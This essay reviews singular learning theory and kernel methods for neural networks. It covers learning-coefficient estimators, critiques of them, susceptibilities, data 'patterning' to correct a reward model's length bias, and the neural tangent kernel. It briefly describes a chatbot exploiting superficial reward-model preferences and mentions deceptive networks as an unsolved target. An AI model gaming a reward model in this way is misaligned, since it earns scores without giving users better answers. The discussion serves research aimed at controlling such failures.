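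$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

the average rise in loss over the sample, multiplied by the inverse temperature.

This gives $\lambda$ because of the volume law from the previous section. If the volume with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, then the density of settings at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Sampling multiplies this density by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$. The average excess loss is then $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

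For a quadratic loss we can calculate the estimate exactly. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma},$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A direction with curvature far above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ adds almost $\tfrac12$, and a flat direction adds nothing. The estimate therefore counts the directions that the data constrain, and halves the count. Directions with intermediate curvature add a fraction that depends on the sampler's settings.

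We can see this in the two-weight network $f=abx$ with true slope 1. Its loss has curvatures 2 and 0 at $(1,1)$, and 4.25 and 0 at $(2,\tfrac12)$, but $\lambda=\tfrac12$ at both points. With $\gamma=1$ and $n\beta=1$, the formula estimates $\lambda$ as 0.33 at the first point and 0.40 at the second. With $n\beta=100$, the estimates are 0.498 and 0.499. The two estimates agree closely only when the inverse temperature is high enough.

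The formula also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, and training rarely stops exactly at one. For example, a model with one parameter and loss $\tfrac12 w^2$ has $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Starting the sampler at $w=0.2$ with $n\beta=100$ and $\gamma=1$ gives an estimate of about $-1.5$, because most samples have lower loss than the starting point. A learning coefficient can't be negative, so the error is obvious, at least in this example.

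SGLD adds errors of its own. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, acknowledge that a constant step size leaves a bias that never disappears, and that the usual convergence proofs rest on assumptions that singular models probably violate. It is also hard to tell whether a particular run has converged. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that tuning the sampler is resource-intensive when the correct value is unknown. It gives an algorithm for computing exact values, but only for polynomials in two variables, so tuning the sampler for a language model remains partly guesswork.

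### Tests on small networks

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimator on several small models, two of which have known learning coefficients. The best result came from a linear network that maps 100 numbers to 100 numbers through a hidden layer of $r$ neurons. If the true map has rank $r$, the theory gives $\lambda = 100r-0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates had the terms $87.3r-0.43r^2$, so it had the right shape, but the linear term was about 13% too small and the quadratic term 14% too small.

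The estimates were less accurate for polynomial regression. The model is regular, so $\lambda$ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower than that and fell further when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Lakkapragada explains this by saying that restricting the inputs lets different coefficients produce the same function. That can't be right, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have identical coefficients.

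The formula for a quadratic loss suggests a more mundane explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the loss has a curvature of about $2\times10^{-14}$ in the direction of the $x^{20}$ coefficient. With $\gamma=1$, the value Lakkapragada used, this direction would start to affect the estimate only when $n\beta$ reached tens of trillions. The experiment also used 500 data points for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, so above degree 499 the measured loss is exactly flat in some directions. The estimator therefore probably returned what the formula predicts, which is not the same as $\lambda$ at practical settings.

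In a third test, Lakkapragada trained autoencoders, networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The estimate rose almost linearly with the dimension of the data ($R^2=0.998$), but no one has yet derived this relationship.

Lakkapragada also asked whether free energy could predict when abrupt changes happen, such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The hypothesis, borrowed from chemical kinetics, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the fitted line explained little of the variation in their waiting times. For 60 even smaller networks that go through several abrupt changes, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the changes. I would not draw strong conclusions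 from either result.

### Does the geometry match the mechanism?

Researchers had meanwhile applied the estimator to language models. Jesse Hoogland and co-workers used it to identify stages of learning in small transformers. George Wang and co-workers computed it for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. This let them distinguish heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms were already known. Einar Urdshals and co-workers connected $\lambda$ with how far a network can be compressed, and applied the estimator to Pythia, a public family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters.

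Ji and colleagues observe that nobody had independently established what the parts of a large model do, as had been done for the small ones, so they had nothing to check a change in the estimate against. They therefore first identified a mechanism in Pythia-1B without using any geometry, then compared it with the estimate at all 154 checkpoints that the model's developers saved during training.

The task was to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent unclosed one in a string of nested brackets of several types. Pythia-1B does this correctly at about 60% of positions by the end of training. It has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the blocks that process each position separately). Ji and colleagues removed components, observed the effect on predictions, and assigned 26 of them to a circuit with five stages. The circuit encodes the brackets, tracks those still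 open, identifies the required type, maps it to a closing bracket and shapes the final prediction. When they deleted the information about open brackets from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random information of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

In the geometric half of the experiment, the SGLD sampler under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. When the pull back to $w^*$ was strong enough to prevent this, the samples depended only on the pull and carried no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with small random displacements of one component at a time, and kept only those that left the predictions almost unchanged.

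Within that region the loss was very nearly quadratic. At a moderately high inverse temperature, higher-order terms changed the typical estimate by only 0.03%. The local estimate therefore contained essentially the same information as the curvature, which statisticians could measure long before singular learning theory.

Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's geometry changed at the same points in training as its causal effect, which they measured by how much the predictions shifted when they removed the component. They compared the changes between neighbouring checkpoints by rank correlation, after correcting for overall loss, weight size and training step. To see how much of the agreement belonged to the individual component, they also compared its geometry with the median effect of all 144 components. The figures are medians over components:

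| Geometric quantity | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature (Fisher trace) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to rescaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The total curvature follows causal effects, but mostly because both follow a trend that the whole model shares. Some of the match is specific to the component, since for 82% of components the curvature matched their own effect better than it typically matched other components' effects. The count of constrained directions is the quantity closest to $\lambda$ and is more specific, but it hardly followed causal effects among the 26 components in the circuit (0.09). Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data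 already constrain, which raises the curvature but not the count. The near-perfect figure in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because rescaling an output slightly is a mild version of removing it.

Redundancy caused another mismatch, because the eight attention heads in the first layer do overlapping work. Their summed curvature followed the sum of the effects of removing each head separately (0.71), but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Anyone who monitored components one at a time for signs of a new capability could miss a capability spread over several of them.

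Estimates from the far-ranging SGLD samples did follow the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket (0.46), which none of the local quantities did. But they mainly reflected how the loss grows beyond its quadratic part, which was again a trend common to all components. All these results come from one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the estimated coefficient and causal effect at the final checkpoint dropped from 0.64 to 0.16.

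### Vaintrob's objection

Another measurement from Pythia-1B bears on whether these estimates are learning coefficients at all. If a component's constrained directions were clearly separated from its flat ones, the count of constrained directions would level off as the inverse temperature rose. Instead, it quadrupled with each tenfold increase over a hundredfold range, and grew even faster beyond that. The curvatures form a continuum, so the count depends on the highest inverse temperature the experimenter uses.

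Dmitry Vaintrob, who has co-written work on the estimator, expected something like this. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts Watanabe's theorem and likes much of the experimental work, but denies that the experiments confirm the theorem. Every posterior has an average loss, a free energy and a response to changed data, just as every gas has a temperature and a heat capacity. $\hat\lambda$ is one of these thermodynamic quantities, so it can track learning well even in a model whose posterior is unrelated to any singularity.

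Part of Vaintrob's case is that the theorem needs the singularity to be exact. Singular loss functions have measure zero, so almost any small disturbance makes them regular. For example, the one-parameter loss $w^4$ has $\lambda=\tfrac14$, and adding $0.001w^2$ makes the model regular, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Yet the estimate for the disturbed loss, with no pull towards $w^*$, is 0.27 at $n\beta=10{,}000$ and reaches 0.49 only at $n\beta=100$ million. For any realistic amount of data, the estimate is therefore close to the $\tfrac14$ of the original singular loss rather than the $\tfrac12$ that the theorem gives for the disturbed one.

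A theory of near-singularities could still be useful, and some singularities survive disturbance because they come from exact symmetries of the architecture. In the two-weight network, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ never changes the function, whatever the data. Vaintrob grants that such symmetries exist but thinks their contribution is small compared with the effects people measure.

His other example is meant to show that relying on near-singularities fails too. Suppose a network has to approximate a matrix as the product of two others. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, and if some of them are exactly zero, the theory predicts the free energy. In trained networks, Vaintrob reports, most singular values roughly follow a power law $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha=0.4$, the hundredth value is 0.16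 and the thousandth is 0.06. To apply the theory, we would have to choose a cut-off and treat everything below it as zero and everything above it as large. But neighbouring values near the hundredth differ by less than half a percent, so there is no clear gap at which to put the cut-off. Vaintrob says that the resulting prediction gets even the power of $n$ with which the free energy grows wrong, but he leaves out the calculation, so this claim still needs checking. He also cites a physics calculation for modular addition in which the leading free energy comes from the statistics of many neurons rather than from a single singular point.

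Both examples reflect a worry about the order of limits. Watanabe's theorem fixes the number of parameters and lets the amount of data grow, but in the worst case the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Vaintrob admits that worst cases often do not occur in practice.

Defenders of the theory can answer some of these objections. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney et al., 2026) cites earlier validation studies in which the sampling method recovered information about local geometry, and Lakkapragada's linear network gave a curve close to the predicted one. But that network was built to have an exact singularity, and Vaintrob says real networks lack one. The missing plateau in Pythia-1B is evidence for his view, although that result covers only single components on one task. Even if he is wrong, the theory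 describes the posterior, not training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometric account also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

I think Vaintrob is right about what the existing measurements establish, but the practical consequences are limited because some of the most useful work in this field doesn't depend on the singular expansion.

### Susceptibilities

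A susceptibility measures how a property of the trained network responds to a small change in its training data. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation responds to an external field. Garrett Baker and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025.

Let $\phi(w)$ be the property, for instance the loss on some set of test questions. Replace a fraction $h$ of the training distribution with data of another kind, and write $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ for the average of $\phi$ over the posterior that results. The susceptibility is

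$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}\,[\phi,\ \Delta L],$$

where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The second equality holds because changing the data multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L(w)}$. Settings that do well on the new data gain weight, and the average of $\phi$ moves if those settings also tend to have unusual values of $\phi$. We can therefore predict the effect of new data from samples of the old posterior, without retraining.

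For example, we can fit a line of slope $s$ through the origin to data with true slope 1 and inputs of mean square 1. With a flat prior, the posterior for $s$ is Gaussian with variance $1/(n\beta)$. We then give a little weight to the point $(1,2)$, which lies on the line of slope 2. Here $\Delta L = \tfrac32 - s$, so the susceptibility of the slope is $1/(n\beta)$. Shifting 1% of the weight to the new point raises the average slope by 0.01, as expected.

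This derivation uses linear response theory, which physicists developed for systems near equilibrium. It does not rely on singularities and works for regular and singular models alike.

Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to predict how changing the training data would affect learning. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on $16\times16$ grids in which each site is occupied with probability $h$, keeping only grids where occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. From susceptibilities restricted to sites that had to be occupied for the path to exist, they inferred that the network learns about paths more effectively from sparse grids than from dense ones. They then retrained the network on data biased towards sparse or dense grids, and the networks given more sparse grids learned to produce paths sooner, as predicted. In a second network, which simulated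 colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at the stage of training when the network learned to handle collisions, but this shows only that the two changes coincided and did not test a prediction.

### Choosing data to steer what a network learns

If susceptibilities give the effect of changing the data, we can run the calculation backwards and ask which change in the data would have a desired effect. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with one row for each property and one column for each kind of data. A small change $dh$ in the data then moves the properties by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, up to a constant. Given a desired $d\mu$, they choose

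$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse. This is the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect, as long as some change does.

Wang and Murfet tried the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models learn an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". Wang and Murfet made the circuit form earlier or later, or prevented it from forming, by giving more or less weight to the training tokens they had identified using the matrix.

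Their other experiment is a simplified version of a problem that matters for safety. They trained transformers to recognise properly nested brackets, using data on which two algorithms both always give the right answer. One algorithm checks the nesting, while the other only checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, so it would accept ")(". Testing a network on data like the training data can't reveal which algorithm it has learned.

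Under the free-energy formula, if two solutions have equal loss, a difference of $\Delta\lambda$ in their learning coefficients changes the odds between them by a factor of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. When $n$ is 10,000, a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 10,000. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one, and retraining on the adjusted data shifted the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

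This is the best evidence so far that $\lambda$ can guide an intervention. But the calculation selected strings that are almost nested or almost balanced, which a thoughtful engineer might have chosen anyway. The argument also assumes that stochastic gradient descent tends to find the solutions around which the posterior concentrates, which Wang and Murfet describe as a hypothesis, not a theorem.

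### Correcting a reward model

The largest test of patterning uses a reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The chatbot can therefore exploit any superficial preference in the reward model. Many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues regard controlling this preference as a litmus test, because if we can't control something so simple, we have little reason to expect that we can control more important behaviour.

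They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of answers. To measure the bias, they used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. In the Easy set the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in the Normal set the styles match, and in the Hard set the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted. The original model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, where guessing at random would score about 50%.

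The properties to change were the losses on the three sets. Wang and colleagues asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Normal and Hard, computed the susceptibility of each loss to each training pair, and gave pair $j$ the weight

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu)_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained the reward model again from the beginning. They also tried a finer target, with separate losses for five subject areas. The results are percentages of correct choices, averaged over five runs, with a second benchmark in the last column:

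| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. The model gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy. The gain on Hard was 36 points for chat and almost nothing for computer code. On Normal, where Wang and colleagues had also aimed for a lower loss, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The intervention therefore removed much of the bias but did not make the model better at judging answers of equal style.

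The procedure had one severe side effect. On the Easy version of RM-Bench's prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. Training on these pairs teaches a model not to refuse needlessly, but it also rewards length, and the procedure had cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining reduced the loss of accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on the Hard version. The finer target avoided the problem without this repair, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

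I find this diagnosis more valuable than the main result. A method meant to remove a harmless stylistic bias made the model worse at judging when to refuse, and the researchers used quantities from the theory to find the training examples responsible.

Patterning is competitive as a way of removing bias, but it takes a lot of compute. It did far better than simply weighting pairs by length. A rival method called SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside the network, gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with no training. Computing the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. That much compute is easier to justify if the weights can be reused. Those computed for the 9B model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2B Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27B one, but by only 2.8 points in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

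The numbers warrant caution because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Neither benchmark is therefore an independent test. The intervention was also far too strong for linear response theory, which covers small changes. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only a direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding.

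By the standard set out in the opening section, this explanation supports control, because Wang and colleagues used the calculation to choose how to change the data. But the calculation uses linear response, not the resolution of singularities. The three losses are ordinary test losses, and the calculation does not involve $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues note that their method is close to influence functions, an older statistical technique for estimating how each training example affects a model.

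### The argument for safety

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, including Hoogland and Murfet, motivate this work by arguing that training data shape the geometry of the loss, that this geometry shapes the structures that form inside the network, and that these structures determine how the network behaves in new situations. If that is right, developers who understood each of these steps could choose data to produce the behaviour they want, and could check the result by examining the network's internal structures.

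Data shape the geometry by definition, since the loss is an average over the data. Susceptibilities provide a way to calculate this effect, and the grid experiment shows that the calculation can correctly predict the result of something nobody had yet tried.

The inference from geometry to internal structure has much weaker support. In the bracket experiment, a change in the data altered the learning coefficients of two algorithms and also which one the networks learned, but it may have favoured one algorithm for simpler reasons. In Pythia-1B, where researchers knew the mechanism independently, the agreement was mostly a trend common to the whole model, and the count closest to $\lambda$ barely tracked the components that implemented the mechanism. Correlations of this kind also don't show that geometry causes structure, because both could result from the progress of training.

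The evidence linking structure to behaviour comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms. One example is the deletion that cut bracket accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Results like this are still far from answering questions about safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the critical failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

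The reward-model study connects training data all the way to behaviour, but only because a benchmark for the bias already existed. Wang and colleagues say that the method extends to any bias a benchmark can measure, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues were worried about the failures that no benchmark measures. To use patterning against deception, we would need either a set of examples on which deceptive and honest networks differ, or a geometric quantity that distinguishes them without such examples. The bracket experiment used such a quantity to distinguish two known algorithms in a small transformer, but nobody has done this for honesty in a language model.

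## Kernel methods and the neural tangent kernel

Watanabe's theory describes where the posterior concentrates, but not how gradient descent reaches a solution. Kernel methods, an older branch of statistics, let theorists solve the training process for very wide networks, though the solution applies only to networks whose internal features barely change during training.

### Predicting from similarities

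A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. It has to equal an inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, where $\phi$ turns an input into a list of numbers called features, possibly an infinite list. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the $n$ training inputs:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}y,$$

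where $K$ is the matrix of similarities between training inputs and $y$ holds the correct answers.

Suppose each of two training inputs has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and their correct answers are 1 and 0. The coefficients are then $\alpha = (\tfrac43, -\tfrac23)$. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second gets the prediction $0.8\times\tfrac43 - 0.4\times\tfrac23 = 0.8$.

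This is ordinary linear regression on the features $\phi(x)$, so training has no bad local minima. Adding a small positive number, called a ridge, to the diagonal of $K$ makes the method fit noisy answers less closely. The main limitation is that the statistician chooses the kernel in advance, so the data determine the weights $\alpha_i$ but not which inputs count as similar.

### Neal's random networks

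The link with neural networks goes back to Radford Neal, who in 1996 studied networks with random weights and no training at all. Take one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and all the weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The output is a sum of $m$ independent random terms, and the factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps its typical size constant as $m$ grows. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly normal, so the random network turns into a Gaussian process. Its covariance is a kernel:

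$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\sigma(b\cdot x)\,\sigma(b\cdot x')\big].$$

Neal proved that the limit exists but gave no formula for the covariance. Williams then calculated it for certain kinds of neuron in *Computing with infinite networks*. For ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the covariance is $\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)/2\pi$, which is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.16 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

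If we use this Gaussian process as a prior over functions and condition on the training answers, the kernel regression formula gives the average prediction exactly. An infinitely wide network therefore makes definite, sensible predictions. But Arora, Du and colleagues point out in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) that this kernel corresponds to training only the last layer by gradient descent and leaving every earlier layer random.

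### Deriving the tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the connection to networks in which every layer trains. Near the starting weights $w_0$, we can expand the network to first order:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$, though usually not in $x$. Its features are the gradients $\nabla f(x;w_0)$, so the corresponding kernel is

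$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0).$$

This is the neural tangent kernel. To see how it governs training, take the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ and let gradient descent run in very small steps. The weights move according to $dw/dt = -\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)\nabla f(x_i)$. Multiplying by $\nabla f(x)$ gives the motion of the output:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

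So each training example changes the output at $x$ in proportion to its current error and its similarity to $x$. The equation is exact for any network if we recompute $\Theta$ as the weights change. We can solve it when $\Theta$ stays fixed.

In the two-weight network $f=abx$, the kernel is $(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$, and it does not stay fixed. Starting from $a=b=0.1$, training raises $a^2+b^2$ from 0.02 to 2. Now give the network $m$ hidden neurons and the same scaling as before, $f = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jb_jx$. Write $s$ for the slope and $k = \frac1m\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$ for the size of the kernel. If the true slope is 1 and the inputs have mean square 1, then

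$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k(1-s), \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \frac{4s(1-s)}{m}.$$

The slope must change by the same amount at any width, but the kernel changes $m$ times more slowly. If training starts from $s=0$ and $k=2$, the kernel ends at $2\sqrt{1+1/m}$, a rise of 41% for one neuron, 0.5% for a hundred and 0.005% for ten thousand.

Each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, which changes the slope by about $1/m$. The changes from all $m$ neurons have the same sign, so they add up to a total change in slope of order 1. The effects of these weight movements on the kernel have random signs and mostly cancel.

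Jacot and colleagues proved the general version for networks of any depth. As the layers widen, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variances of the starting weights, and it then stays constant during training. The limit obeys a recursion over layers:

$$\Theta^{(L+1)} = \Theta^{(L)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)} + \Sigma^{(L+1)}.$$

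Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the Gaussian process, and $\dot\Sigma$ is the same kind of average with $\sigma$ replaced by its derivative. The first term comes from training the earlier layers, and the second from training the last layer.

Their proof needs a smooth nonlinear function, a finite training time, and layers that become infinitely wide one after another. Arora and colleagues removed these restrictions for ReLU networks, showing that a network of large but finite width, trained to the end, gives nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with $\Theta$, provided its initial output is small. For three hidden layers, Arora and colleagues' proof guarantees that the kernel at the start of training is within 0.4 of its limit only if the width is at least about 7.3 million, multiplied by a logarithm and an unspecified constant. Experiments show good agreement at far smaller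 widths, so the proof probably requires much more width than necessary.

### Which patterns come first

With a fixed kernel, the errors on the training examples obey a linear equation whose matrix is $\Theta$ evaluated on all pairs of training inputs. The component of the errors along each eigenvector of this matrix shrinks independently, as $e^{-\mu_i t}$, where $\mu_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

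Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01. After 100 units of time, the first component has shrunk to $e^{-100}$ of its original size, which is effectively zero, while the second has shrunk only to $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Reaching 1% takes about 4.6 units of time for the first component and 460 for the second.

Two training inputs that look almost alike to the network produce exactly this situation. If the kernel is 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two, the eigenvalue is 1 for the average of the two outputs and 0.01 for their difference. Let the correct answers be 1 and 0, and start with both outputs at zero:

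| Time | Output for the first input | Output for the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 460 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The network first gives both inputs the average answer and learns to tell them apart much later. Suppose the inputs were a harmless request and a dangerous one in nearly the same words, with a target output of 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. A developer who stopped training at time 5 would have a model that had learned the average correctly but barely distinguished the two requests.

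Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits and found 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost a constant function, so a network learns the average answer about 42 times faster than anything that separates one digit from another. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 towards a target that differed from the initial output only along the second pattern. In theory, the output should move in a straight line towards the target. The wider networks followed this line more closely, while the narrower ones seemed to converge faster, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

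In many standard kernels, small eigenvalues belong to rapidly varying functions, which often include the noise, so stopping early leaves the noise unlearned. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, confirmed that early stopping and a ridge penalty have closely matching effects. The order in which a network learns functions depends on the kernel, and so on the architecture and the inputs. A pattern that people find simple can have a small eigenvalue, so networks do not necessarily learn simple things first.

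### Zero training loss and learning curves

The fixed kernel explains how gradient descent can reach zero training loss without getting stuck, even though the loss is not convex in the network's weights. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue $\mu_{\min}$ is positive, the training loss falls to zero at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu_{\min}t}$. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel has only positive eigenvalues when the inputs are distinct points on a sphere, the network has at least one hidden layer and the nonlinear function is not a polynomial. Several other groups proved at about the same time that gradient descent reaches zero training error in networks of large finite width.

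These theorems hold for any labels, including random ones. They explain the training results in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where networks fitted random labels perfectly, but they don't explain the test results.

For test error, theorists have derived formulas for the average performance of kernel regression. Let $\mu_i$ now be the eigenvalues over the whole distribution of inputs. With $n$ examples, no noise and no ridge, find the number $\kappa$ for which

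$$\sum_i c_i = n, \qquad c_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa}.$$

On average, kernel regression recovers a fraction $c_i$ of pattern $i$. If the true function contains pattern $i$ with squared size $v_i^2$, the expected squared error on new inputs is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_j c_j^2}\;\sum_i(1-c_i)^2v_i^2.$$

If a kernel has ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.01, and there are 100 training examples, then $\kappa = 0.1$. The method recovers 91% of each strong pattern but only 9% of each weak one. The expected error is about 1% of the true function's variance if that function consists of strong patterns, and 99% if it consists of weak ones.

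The derivation approximates the values of the patterns on random inputs as independent Gaussian numbers. But it gives a predicted error rather than a loose upper bound, and it applies to any network wide enough to behave like its kernel. Simon and colleagues count kernel regression among the field's solvable settings and compare these to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. The comparison is apt because physicists learn a lot from the hydrogen atom while recognizing that large molecules are more complicated.

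### Frozen features

In the infinite-width limit, each hidden neuron's response to a given input hardly changes during training. The network's output still changes because the tiny shifts in very many neurons add up. This is called lazy training. A lazy network learns how to combine the enormous collection of random features it starts with, but it doesn't learn new ones.

A theory with frozen features leaves out much of what matters for safety. It can describe how a model's outputs change during training, but not how mechanisms form inside the network, whether they are the induction and bracket circuits in the previous section or mechanisms that support honest or deceptive answers.

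Learning also needs more data when the features are frozen, as the formula for $c_i$ shows. The fractions $c_i$ add up to at most $n$, because $n$ examples can determine only $n$ independent patterns. Suppose the inputs lie on a sphere in 100 dimensions. If the starting weights have no preferred direction, the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, and all independent quadratic patterns share one eigenvalue. There are 5,049 of these patterns, so with 1,000 examples the method recovers at most 20% of each. There are 171,600 cubic patterns, and it recovers at most 0.6% of each. These limits hold even if the true function depends on only one direction in the input, because the kernel cannot concentrate on that direction.

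A network can generalise worse under lazy training, in which its weights barely move from their starting values, than when they move further. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used a small "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons and 303 weights to generate data in 100 dimensions. They then trained a "student" network with 50 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using starting weights of different sizes. As the starting weights grew, training became lazy and the test error rose until it matched that of the linear approximation. The student generalised much better with small starting weights. Every run used the same number of examples, so the experiment does not measure how many more lazy training would need to do as well.

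### Why width is not the cause

Chizat and colleagues argued that lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output, and that almost any model can be made lazy by multiplying its output by a large number $\alpha$. Many researchers had attributed lazy training to having very many parameters.

The two-weight network shows this with a single hidden neuron. Let $f=\alpha\,abx$, start at $a=1$, $b=0$, and train until the slope is 1. The product $ab$ only has to reach $1/\alpha$, so the weights barely move when $\alpha$ is large. The quantity $a^2+b^2$ rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1+4/\alpha^2}$, an increase of 124% for $\alpha=1$, 2% for $\alpha=10$ and 0.02% for $\alpha=100$.

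For a general model $h$ with target $y^*$ and squared loss, training is lazy if

$$\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

where $Dh$ and $D^2h$ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first factor is the distance the output has to travel, and the second compares the model's curvature with its slope. A model that starts close to its target can therefore be lazy at an ordinary scale, which is one reason to treat fine-tuning as nearly linear.

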